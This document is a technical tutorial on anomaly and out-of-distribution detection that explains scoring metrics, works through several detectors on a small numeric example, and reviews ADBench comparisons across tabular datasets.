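# Detecting unfamiliar inputs: what anomaly and out-of-distribution benchmarks show for tabular, image and text data

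## What detectors of unfamiliar inputs do and how they are scored

Anomaly detection means picking out inputs that differ markedly from familiar data. A detector learns from a collection of familiar data, called the normal data, and then gives each new input a number, the anomaly score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. Banks use detectors to look for fraudulent payments, and factories use them to find faulty products. Detectors can also guard other machine-learning models. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for photographs of food. If a user uploads a selfie, the system should reject it, because the classifier alone would label it as a dish.

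The input can be a row of a table, an image or a piece of text. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a large comparison of detectors, includes a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions, each a row of 29 numbers. Of these transactions, 492 are fraudulent, and a good detector gives them higher scores than the rest. MVTec-AD, a collection of images from industrial production, includes photographs of carpet, some with a cut in the fabric. For text, a common source is AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. A detector trained only on its sports reports should give a high score to an article about company earnings.

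*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. Suppose the normal data follow a distribution with density p⁺(x), which is large where normal inputs are common. An anomaly is then any point x with p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small threshold τ. Because p⁺ is almost never known, a detector has to estimate either p⁺ or the boundary of the region where it is high. One natural anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density. This approach assumes that normal data are concentrated in a limited part of the space of possible inputs. It also assumes a specified context, since a day below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica.

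### Anomalies, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

Several research communities work on this problem under different names. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use horses to distinguish anomalies, outliers and novelties. If the normal data are horses, a zebra is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier because it is rare but still a horse. A breed that did not exist when the detector was trained is a novelty. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a classifier has learnt several labelled classes, such as different animals, and the task is to detect new inputs that belong to none of them, such as a flower.

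The tasks also differ in what counts as unfamiliar. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, anomaly detection treats all the normal data as one group and looks for either sensory or semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly is the same kind of thing with an altered surface, like the cut carpet, while a semantic anomaly is a different kind of thing. Novelty detection looks only for semantic differences, usually to find new items that may be worth learning from. OOD detection also looks mainly for new classes, but it must preserve the classifier's accuracy on the old ones. Most OOD research does not aim to flag a sketch of a dog given to a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, because the classifier should usually be able to handle it. Medical imaging is one exception, because a cautious developer may want the model to refuse anything that deviates from its training data.

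In practice, these terms overlap. Yang and colleagues treat novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection as the same problem, and Ruff and colleagues use one word for anomalies, outliers and novelties because they consider the methods for finding them essentially the same. Authors also disagree about the training data. In the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), anomaly detectors typically learn from normal samples only. Han and colleagues instead distinguish anomaly detection by the fact that it usually does not assume the training set is free of anomalies. When comparing two results, it is therefore more useful to know what each detector was trained on than what its task is called.

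### What the detector learns from

In the unsupervised setting the training data carry no labels and may contain anomalies. Ruff and colleagues write the data as a mixture,

$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^{+} + \eta\,P^{-},$$

where P⁺ is the distribution of normal data, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contamination rate. With η = 0.05, one training example in twenty is an anomaly that nobody has noticed. The higher the rate, the more the detector's picture of normality stretches to take the anomalies in. In some versions of the task the detector scores the very data it learnt from; in others it scores fresh inputs. Han and colleagues chose fresh inputs, training on 70% of each dataset and testing on the remaining 30%.

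In the one-class setting, the detector learns from normal data alone, with no contamination. This fits a factory with a stock of good parts, though Ruff and colleagues point out that data confidently checked to be all normal are rather rare.

Sometimes a few anomalies are labelled, perhaps because investigators have confirmed some past frauds, while most of the data is unlabelled. With full labels, every training example is marked as normal or anomalous, and an ordinary two-class classifier is enough. But that classifier can miss kinds of anomaly that were not in its training data, such as a new type of machine failure or a new method of attack.

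Papers use "semi-supervised" in two different ways. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean training on clean normal samples. Ruff and colleagues use it to mean training on a large amount of unlabelled data plus a few labels, and they call the other usage confusing.

OOD research starts from a classifier already trained on several labelled classes. A post-hoc detector computes a score from that classifier without retraining it. The earliest version uses the classifier's largest class probability as the score. If no class gets more than, say, 40%, the detector treats the input as suspect. Yang and colleagues note that post-hoc detectors are practical because retraining a model already in production can cost too much.

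### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

Someone must pick a threshold to turn scores into decisions, and every input that scores above it is flagged. The right threshold depends on how serious a missed anomaly is and how serious a false alarm is. Benchmark designers seldom know either, so they prefer measures that cover all thresholds at once.

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so it is easy to compute by hand. If four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two anomalies score 3.5 and 5, there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one normal input and one anomaly. The anomaly at 5 scores higher than all four normal inputs,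 and the anomaly at 3.5 scores higher than three. The anomaly therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, giving an AUROC of 87.5%. A tied pair would count as half.

An AUROC of 100% means perfect ordering, and random scores give 50%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to score anomalies as more familiar than normal data. Ruff and colleagues trained a detector on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits blurred as if by frosted glass. The detector used kernel density estimation, which measures how densely normal examples lie around a point. Its AUROC was 8.0%, meaning that in about 92 of every 100 pairs of a clean and a blurred digit, the blurred one got the lower anomaly score. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 92%, but it would also lower the same detector's result on digits with an added stripe from 100% to 0%. Without labelled anomalies, nobody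 can tell in advance whether to reverse the scores.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies. Average precision, also called AUPR, is the mean of the precision values at each anomaly when inputs are ranked from highest score to lowest. In the example, the top scores are 5 (anomaly), 4 (normal) and 3.5 (anomaly). Precision is 1/1 at the first anomaly and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 83.3%.

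FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, so lower is better. With two anomalies, the threshold has to catch both, so it sits at 3.5 and flags one of the four normal inputs, or 25%. Published figures need careful reading because OOD papers often treat normal inputs as the class to be found, which is how Yang and colleagues describe evaluation. FPR95 then means the share of anomalies accepted when the system accepts 95% of normal inputs. In the six scores above, accepting all four normal inputs also accepts the anomaly at 3.5, so FPR95 is 50% instead of 25%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

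Now repeat each normal score ten times and leave the two anomalies alone. The detector separates the two groups exactly as well as before.

| Measure | 4 normal, 2 anomalies | 40 normal, 2 anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| FPR95 | 25% | 25% |
| Average precision | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| Chance level of average precision | 33.3% | 4.8% |

Average precision falls because ten normal inputs now rank between the first anomaly and the second. Its chance level also falls, since random scores give an average precision equal to the share of anomalies. That share varies widely between datasets. In the collection of Han and colleagues, it is 0.17% for the fraud data and 39.9% for SpamBase, a table of emails. An average precision of 40% is therefore about the chance level on SpamBase but more than two hundred times the chance level on the fraud data. Averaging scores from the two datasets,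 or ranking datasets by such scores, makes little sense.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how the two measures are related. Let t run over the scores of the anomalies, let FPR(t) be the share of normal inputs that score at least t, and let F(t) be the share of all inputs that do. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - P(\text{normal})\;\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right].$$

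In the six-score example, FPR(t) is 0 at the anomaly scoring 5 and 1/4 at the one scoring 3.5. The mean is 1/8, and subtracting it from 1 gives 87.5% again. Only the second formula includes P(normal), the share of normal data. It also divides by F(t), which gives extra weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where few inputs score as high.

Researchers disagree about which measure to trust when anomalies are rare. Ruff and colleagues warn that AUROC can then look too good and consider average precision more informative. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives a simulated example in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how the detector will be used, not just on how rare anomalies are. Their argument is more convincing, because the formulas show that the measures differ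 in how they weight ranking errors. Average precision suits a fraud office that can review only a fixed number of cases a day, because it gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. When detectors are compared with no particular use in mind, there is no reason to count some misordered pairs more than others, so AUROC is suitable.

### Turning pictures and texts into vectors

Many detectors measure distances or densities among rows of numbers. These detectors work poorly on raw pixels. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a white dog than to other cats. Researchers therefore often pass the image through a pretrained network first and use the vector of numbers it produces, called an embedding.

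Han and colleagues converted each photograph or text into one row of a table, which any tabular detector can score. For photographs they used ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They dropped its final step, which would name a class, and kept the 512 numbers to which the earlier layers reduce each picture. For texts they used BERT, a language model trained on books and the English Wikipedia, and kept the 768 numbers it computes for a marker at the start of the text, which serves as a summary of the whole.

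A detector that works on embeddings can use only the differences that the embedding preserves. If ResNet-18 maps a scratched part and an undamaged one to nearly the same vector, no detector applied to those vectors will separate them. Yao and colleagues found that changing the pretrained features changes the ranking of the methods, so they gave every method the same features. An AUROC for images or text therefore reflects both the embedding and the detector. "Trained on normal data only" also becomes a looser claim, because a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on many of the objects that a benchmark may later label anomalous.

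### How a classification dataset becomes a benchmark

Real anomalies are scarce and expensive to label, so researchers often adapt datasets built for other purposes. In one-versus-rest conversion, they treat one class as normal and the others as anomalous. Han and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took 5,000 images from one class as normal data and added 263 from the other nine, so that anomalies made up 5% of the total. They repeated this with each class as the normal one and averaged the results. They did the same with the topics in AG News.

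Benchmarks differ in where their unfamiliar inputs come from. Yang and colleagues describe one that treats six of the ten handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. Out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks usually take unfamiliar inputs from a second dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Other benchmarks create or collect anomalies instead of relabelling existing classes. MNIST-C artificially corrupts clean digits, and MVTec-AD uses real manufacturing defects.

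Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, defend conversion by arguing that different classes come from different real processes, whereas points from the far tail of a single distribution are only rare examples of the same thing. Conversion also lets the experimenter control how common the anomalies are and how closely they resemble the normal data. Ruff and colleagues object that anomalies made this way are too uniform. For example, a detector that separates cats from ships may never be tested on a cat photograph spoilt by noise.

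The label in such a benchmark is a proxy for unfamiliarity, but it may not match how unusual an input is. Detectors find statistical outliers, and users usually hope that these are the anomalies of interest, a working hypothesis that Emmott and colleagues call "outliers-as-targets". Some datasets give little reason to expect this. Han and colleagues labelled the negative reviews in two collections, from Amazon and IMDb, as anomalies, but negative reviews are not strange and use much the same words as positive ones. Spam is also common in SpamBase, where two in five emails are labelled as anomalies. Anomalies that closely resemble one another can even form a dense cluster, which a density-based detector treats as normal.

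Inputs labelled normal can also be unusual. A Falabella among the normal horses may be the oddest picture in the set, but if the detector gives it the highest score, the benchmark counts that as an error. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that experts in each field usually draw the line between normal data, noise and anomalies to suit their own application. An AUROC near 50% may therefore mean that the detector learnt the normal data badly, or that it learnt them well but the labels mark a distinction that has little to do with how unusual an input is.

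## How the main detectors compute an anomaly score

Detectors that work on vectors differ mainly in how they measure unfamiliarity. Some measure how far an input lies from the normal data. Some count the random cuts needed to separate the input from other points, and others compress the input and measure how much is lost. Unlike the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores common in OOD research, these methods need no trained classifier. They also need no labelled anomalies, so each relies on an assumption about where anomalies lie.

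A small example shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose the normal data are eight numbers in two groups, a tight one at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a sparse one at 10, 12, 14 and 16. A new input, the query, has the value 0.9. That is 0.6 from the edge of the tight group, or twice the group's width, so a person might well call it an anomaly. Several standard detectors nevertheless give it a lower anomaly score than they give some of the normal points.

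### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour detector (kNN) stores the training data and scores an input x by its distance to the k-th closest stored point, x⁽ᵏ⁾:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert x - x^{(k)} \rVert .$$

Some versions use the average distance to all k neighbours instead. This family of methods assumes that anomalies lie in sparse regions, far from dense clusters of normal points (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, *LUNAR*, 2021).

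With k = 2, the neighbours of 0.9 are 0.3 and 0.2, at distances of 0.6 and 0.7, so its score is 0.7. When each normal point is scored against the other seven, those in the tight group score 0.1 or 0.2 and those in the sparse group score 2 or 4. kNN therefore ranks 0.9 as more familiar than every point in the sparse group. Any threshold low enough to flag 0.9 also flags the sparse group, which is half of the normal data. With 0.9 as the only anomaly, the AUROC is 50%.

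The choice of k matters most when anomalies resemble one another, because more than k similar anomalies can all get low scores. Suppose the training data also contain three unnoticed anomalies at 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. With k = 2, each has two close neighbours and scores at most 0.2, as low as the tight group. With k = 3, the third neighbour is in one of the normal groups, so the scores rise to at least 4.7.

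Distances also depend on units. In a table with income in dollars and age in years, income dominates the distance unless someone rescales the columns. Goodge and colleagues warn that distances become less meaningful in very high-dimensional spaces, so image detectors such as PatchCore use nearest-neighbour distances between embeddings of image patches.

### Local outlier factor

The difficulty with 0.9 is that the same distance scale applies to two groups of different density. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues designed the local outlier factor (LOF) for this situation. Their paper, *LOF* (2000), describes 400 points in a sparse cluster, 100 in a dense one, and a single point just outside the dense cluster. If that point is closer to the dense cluster than the sparse points are to one another, a rule with one fixed distance cannot flag it without also flagging sparse points. LOF instead compares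 the density around each point with the density around its neighbours.

The calculation has three steps. LOF begins with the reachability distance of x from a neighbour o, which is the ordinary distance d(x, o) or the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger:

$$\text{reach}_k(x,o)=\max\{\,k\text{-dist}(o),\; d(x,o)\,\}.$$

The larger value smooths out chance variation among points that lie very close together. LOF then defines the local density of x as the inverse of its average reachability distance from its k neighbours, N(x):

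$$\text{lrd}_k(x)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(x)}\text{reach}_k(x,o)\right)^{-1}.$$

Finally, it divides the average density of the neighbours by the density of x:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N(x)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)} .$$

A value near 1 means that x has surroundings about as dense as those of its neighbours. For 0.9, the ordinary distances of 0.6 and 0.7 exceed the neighbours' own second-neighbour distances (0.2 for the point at 0.3 and 0.1 for the point at 0.2), so they are also the reachability distances. Their mean is 0.65, which gives a density of 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54. The calculation for the query and 10 also needs the densities of their neighbours:

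| Point | Two nearest neighbours | Reachability distances | Density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 6.67 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 6.67 | 1.0 |
| **0.9 (query)** | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 1.54 | **4.3** |
| 10 | 12 and 14 | 2 and 4 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 10 and 14 | 4 and 2 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 12 and 16 | 2 and 4 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

The neighbours of 0.9 have a density of 6.67, so its LOF is 6.67/1.54, or about 4.3. The neighbours of 10 have the same low density as 10 itself, so its LOF is 1.0. All eight normal points get exactly 1.0, so LOF separates the query from them perfectly.

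The same comparison can exaggerate small deviations. A query at 0.5, only 0.2 beyond the tight group, has an LOF of about 1.7, and so does a query at 20, which is 4 beyond the sparse group. The equal scores are useful if the tight group comes from a very stable sensor and any drift signals a fault, but kNN gives the better ranking if a drift of 0.2 is harmless measurement noise. Deciding which case applies requires information beyond the data.

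LOF also depends on k. Breunig and colleagues advise using at least 10 neighbours to suppress chance variation, so k = 2 is suitable only for calculation by hand. In their example with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points, the members of the 10-point cluster are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35, while those of the 35-point cluster become outliers only from k = 45. Choosing k therefore means deciding how large a group of similar points must be to count as normal. Breunig and colleagues suggest computing LOF for a range of k and keeping each point's highest score.

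Goodge and colleagues tested LOF on 1,000 artificial points in four clusters, plus 15 scattered ones. With a small k, LOF wrongly gave low scores to some regions far from any cluster, partly because the few scattered points there were one another's neighbours. With a large k, it wrongly gave high scores to the entire smallest cluster, which had fewer than k members.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures no distances between points. It assumes that anomalies are few and different, so that random cuts soon leave them alone. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, describe the standard algorithm:

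1. Draw a random subsample of the training data.
2. Pick a feature at random, then a cut value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature.
3. Send points below the cut to the left branch and the others to the right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 within each branch until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
5. Build many such trees, run the input down each one, and average the number of cuts on its path, h(x).

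A short path means a high anomaly score. For trees built from n points, the score is

$$s(x)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The constant c(n) is the average depth of an unsuccessful search in a comparable binary search tree. An input with exactly that average path length scores 0.5, and scores approach 1 as the path gets shorter.

For data on a line, no simulation is necessary. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected path length of a training point. Put the points in ascending order, write gⱼ for the gap between the j-th point and the next one, and set no depth limit. The expected path length is then

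$$E[h(x_i)]=\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_j}{x_i-x_j}+\sum_{j=i}^{n-1}\frac{g_j}{x_{j+1}-x_i}.$$

Each term is the probability that a cut in one particular gap falls on the point's path. For the point at 16, the largest terms are 1 for the gap from 14 to 16, 0.5 for the gap from 12 to 14, 0.33 for the gap from 10 to 12 and 0.62 for the wide gap between the groups. The tight group's tiny gaps add about 0.02, for a total of 2.47 cuts. The point at 10 needs 2.86 cuts.

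The query was not in the training data, so no tree makes a cut to isolate it. Every tree cuts the wide gap between 0.3 and 10 exactly once, at a random place. In 94% of trees, this cut falls to the right of 0.9, and the query follows the same path as 0.3. In the other 6%, it follows the path of 10. The query's expected path length is 3.25 cuts, which gives a score of 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the normal point at 16. Four of the eight normal points (0, 10, 14 and 16) score higher than the query. A query at 1,000, or anywhere else above 16, would follow the path of 16 in every tree and get the same score.

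Zheng and colleagues show that an isolation forest's ability to detect an anomaly depends on where the anomaly lies. A lone anomaly beyond the edge of the data gets the shortest path if the gap between it and the other points is large enough. For an anomaly between two groups of normal points, the required gap grows with the square root of the number of normal points. For kNN, the required gap depends instead on k, which a user can set badly. These results are for one feature, and the same paper shows that the formula already fails for four points in two dimensions.

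With two or more features, cuts parallel to the axes can also make empty regions look familiar. Hariri and colleagues placed one cluster around (0, 10) and another around (10, 0). Cuts through the clusters extend across the plane and cross near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there are no data. An input there passes through many cuts, so the forest scores it as fairly familiar. Hariri and colleagues call these regions "ghost" clusters, and their extended version of the forest avoids them by cutting at random angles.

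### Histograms and tails, one feature at a time

HBOS, short for histogram-based outlier score, builds a separate histogram for each feature and adds up how rare the input's values are:

$$s_{\text{HBOS}}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\frac{1}{\text{height}_j(x_j)} .$$

Here heightⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of the bin that contains the input's value for feature j. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if the features are independent. HBOS can therefore miss an unusual combination of common values. For example, a height of 1.85 metres and a weight of 55 kilograms are each unremarkable among adults, but few adults have both.

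The score for 0.9 depends on the bin width. With ten equal bins between 0 and 16, each 1.6 wide, the query shares a bin with the entire tight group and gets the lowest score. With 32 bins, each 0.5 wide, it falls in an empty bin and gets the highest score. Without labelled anomalies, there is no direct way to tell which width is better.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, avoid bins by using tail probabilities. For each feature, ECOD finds the share of training values at or below the input's value, F̂ⱼ^left, and the share at or above it, F̂ⱼ^right. A small share means that the value is extreme in that direction. The detector then adds the negative logarithms across features:

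$$O_{\text{left}}=-\sum_{j}\log \hat F_j^{\text{left}}(x_j),\qquad O_{\text{right}}=-\sum_{j}\log \hat F_j^{\text{right}}(x_j).$$

An anomaly may be unusually low in one feature and unusually high in another. With d features there are 2ᵈ combinations of tails, too many to try, so ECOD computes one more sum, using each feature's skewness to choose its tail. It uses the left share if the feature's longer tail is on the left, and the right share otherwise. The final score is the largest of the three sums. Because the score is a sum over features, a user can see which features contributed most.

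This method gives 0.9 one of the lowest scores. Half of the training values lie below the query and half above, so both tail terms are −log 0.5 = 0.69. The points at 0 and 16 each have a tail share of one in eight and score 2.08. Only 0.3 and 10 tie with the query, and the other six normal points score higher. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 12.5%, well below chance. The query would get the same score at 5, in the middle of the empty gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design ECOD for data with several peaks, where an outlier can lie in neither tail.

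### Reconstruction error

Other detectors compress the input, restore it, and use the difference as the score. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the training data vary most. If μ is the mean of the training data and the columns of V are those directions, the score is

$$s_{\text{PCA}}(x)=\big\lVert (x-\mu)-VV^{\top}(x-\mu)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

the squared distance from x to the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that PCA has fitted. The assumption is that normal data lie near this surface and anomalies lie off it.

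PCA needs an example with at least two features, because with a single feature, keeping the only direction reproduces every input perfectly. If the normal points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and PCA keeps one direction, that direction is the diagonal. The input (2, 3) lies off the diagonal and has an error of 0.5, while (100, 100) lies on it and has an error of zero, like the normal points. PCA can therefore catch an input that breaks the relationship between features, which HBOS and ECOD ignore, but it can miss an extreme value that preserves the relationship.

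An autoencoder replaces the flat surface with a neural network. An encoder f reduces the input to a shorter code, and a decoder g tries to rebuild the input from that code. Training minimises the average error on the training data, and the same error serves as the anomaly score:

$$s_{\text{AE}}(x)=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2 .$$

The training objective doesn't require the network to rebuild unfamiliar data badly, though the method relies on this. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data, just as PCA does at (100, 100). Their experiments on tabular and image data connect this failure to non-linear autoencoders. The network may also copy everything if its code is as large as the input, while a very small code causes large errors even on normal data.

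### Boundaries and centres

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) looks for a boundary around most of the training data. It first maps each point into a new space through a function φ, and then finds a flat boundary that separates the mapped points from the origin by the widest possible margin:

$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i
\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i\ge 0 .$$

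The vector w gives the direction of the boundary and ρ its offset. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training point falls on the wrong side, and ν caps the share of points that may do so. In practice the algorithm never computes φ. It works with a kernel K, which measures the similarity of two points, and scores an input by

$$s_{\text{SVM}}(x)=\rho-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x),$$

where the αᵢ are weights found in training. An input that resembles few of the heavily weighted points gets a high score.

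The usual Gaussian kernel has a single width for the whole dataset, so the method has the same difficulty with 0.9 as kNN. When ν = 1, all the weights are equal and the method ranks inputs exactly as kernel density estimation does. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the similarities to the eight training points then add up to 3.0 for 0.9 and 1.1 for the normal point at 10, so 0.9 gets a lower anomaly score. A kernel ten times narrower reverses that order, but it also gives a new input at 11, in the middle of the sparse group, a higher anomaly score than 0.9.

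Cluster-based scoring divides the training data into clusters and measures distances to their centres. The best-known version, the cluster-based local outlier factor (CBLOF), separates large clusters from small ones. It scores a point in a large cluster by its distance to that cluster's centre. A point in a small cluster is scored by its distance to the nearest large cluster, so a small clump of anomalies can still score highly. Some versions also multiply the distance by the size of the cluster. In the example, the two groups have centres at 0.15 and 13. Without the size factor, the query scores 0.75, while the points at 10 and 16 score 3 and those at 12 and 14 score 1, so the sparse group outranks the query, as it does with kNN.

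Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, also measures distance to a centre, but it first trains a neural network φ to pull the normal data together. The *Supplementary Material for ADBench*, which accompanies the comparison by Han and colleagues, describes the aim as minimising the volume of a sphere that encloses the network's outputs. A common form of the training objective, with centre c and network weights W, is

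$$\min_{W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2,
\qquad s_{\text{SVDD}}(x)=\lVert \phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2 .$$

To bring the outputs together, the network has to keep what normal inputs share and discard what varies among them. An anomaly stands out only if it lacks something they share. If it differs in a property the network has learnt to discard, its output can be very close to the centre, c. In the extreme case, the network maps every input to c and the score becomes useless. Designers guard against this by fixing c in advance and leaving out the constant terms that would make this mapping easy to learn.

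### LUNAR: learning from neighbour distances

kNN keeps only the k-th distance and discards the other k − 1. Goodge and colleagues built LUNAR to learn how to use all of them. For each input it lists the distances to the k nearest training points and passes this list to a neural network with four hidden layers. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1.

A network trained on normal data alone could succeed by always outputting 0. LUNAR therefore generates artificial anomalies and trains the network to give them a score of 1. It rescales the training data to lie between 0 and 1 and draws some artificial anomalies uniformly from a slightly larger range. Most of these fall far from any normal point and are too easy to recognise. To make harder ones, LUNAR adds a little random noise to about 30% of the features of normal points. The assumption is that real anomalies have neighbour distances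 more like those of the artificial anomalies than like those of normal data.

The query at 0.9 has the distance list (0.6, 0.7). Normal points in the tight group have distances of 0.1 or 0.2, and those in the sparse group have distances between 2 and 4. The network's score doesn't have to rise with distance, so the network could learn to give high scores to distances near 0.6 and low scores to both smaller and larger ones. Whether it does depends on the artificial anomalies and the training.

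The list of distances omits the density around each neighbour, which LOF uses. A query at 2.3 has distances of 2.0 and 2.1, and the normal point at 12 has distances of 2 and 2. LUNAR will usually give the two points nearly equal scores, while LOF gives the query 13.7 and the normal point 1.0.

### Assumptions and the anomalies they miss

| Detector | Assumption about anomalies | Kind of anomaly it should miss |
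|---|---|---|
| kNN | They lie farther from their neighbours than normal points do | A point just outside a tight group when other normal data are sparse |
| LOF | Their surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours | A member of a clump of more than k similar anomalies in the training data |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts isolate them | A point in a gap between groups, or in a "ghost" region |
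| HBOS | At least one feature has a rare value | An unusual combination of common values |
| ECOD | At least one feature is unusually high or low | A point between two groups, or an unusual combination of moderate values |
| PCA | They lie off the flat surface fitted to normal data | An extreme point on that surface |
| Autoencoder | The network reconstructs them badly | Any anomaly that the network happens to reconstruct well |
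| One-class SVM | They lie outside a boundary drawn with one kernel width | A point near a tight group when the kernel is wide |
| CBLOF | They lie far from the centre of every large cluster | A point near a centre, or a clump large enough to count as a large cluster |
| Deep SVDD | They lack what normal inputs share | An anomaly that differs only in properties the network discards |
| LUNAR | Their neighbour distances resemble those of artificial anomalies | A point with the same neighbour distances as normal data elsewhere |

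## Comparisons across dozens of tabular datasets

Each detector makes an assumption about anomalies that fits some tables and not others, so its results on a handful of datasets are weak evidence of how it will do on another. Earlier comparisons were also hard to combine. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* found that researchers had differed in which class they called anomalous, how they split the data and how they chose each detector's settings. It then tested twelve detectors on five widely used tables under the same protocol, and no detector was best on all five.

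### ADBench and its rank test

Han and colleagues designed ADBench to make the comparison much larger, and researchers still use it to report results for new detectors. Of its 57 datasets, 47 are tables from earlier work, in fields from medicine to network security, and 10 are sets of images or texts turned into embeddings. Anomalies make up 5% of the median dataset and at most 40% of any dataset. The benchmark covers 30 algorithms: 14 unsupervised, 7 semi-supervised (meaning they learn from a few labels) and 9 fully supervised.

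Every algorithm ran with its default settings. The 70/30 split left unlabelled anomalies in the unsupervised detectors' training data. The total of 98,436 experiments includes repeats and counts each combination of algorithm, dataset and condition separately. Most experiments test synthetic anomalies, corrupted data or different amounts of labelling, while 3,010 compare unsupervised detectors on the original datasets.

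Default settings are a reasonable choice because a user without labelled anomalies has nothing to tune against. But they also limit the conclusions, since a poor result for kNN may reflect the default k rather than the method.

Han and colleagues concluded that none of the 14 unsupervised detectors was statistically better than the others. They compared detectors in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps between two detectors' scores across datasets by size. Suppose detector A beats detector B by 8, 5, 3 and 1 points of AUROC on four datasets and loses by 2 points on a fifth. With the smallest gap ranked 1 and the largest ranked 5, A's wins have ranks 5, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 13, and its loss has rank 2. If neither detector had an advantage, each gap would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur 19% of the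 time, which is far too often to rule out chance.

Fourteen detectors form 91 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold four or five pairs would look different by luck alone. Holm's correction guards against this with stricter thresholds. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/91, or about 0.0005, the next below 0.05/90, and so on until one fails.

Two detectors that fail such a test may still differ, because a real advantage can miss the threshold if it is small, or if it appears on some datasets and reverses on others. The 14 detectors did not all perform alike, either. Deep SVDD did worse than most of the simpler methods and came last on 15 of the 47 tables, which Han and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training and tuning neural networks without labels.

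The test also covers the collection as a whole, so it is of little help to someone with one particular table. ECOD beat kNN on 31 of the 47 tables but lost by more than 50 points on one of the other 16.

### How much results vary between tables

That table is vowels, a set of 1,456 speech recordings with 12 features each. The full results for vowels and four other tables show how far the same detector can rise or fall (AUROC in %):

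| Dataset | kNN | LOF | CBLOF | HBOS | ECOD | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vowels | 97.3 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 72.2 | 45.8 | 73.9 |
| wine | 45.0 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 91.4 | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| musk | 69.9 | 41.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| speech | 51.0 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| yeast | 39.1 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 37.8 |

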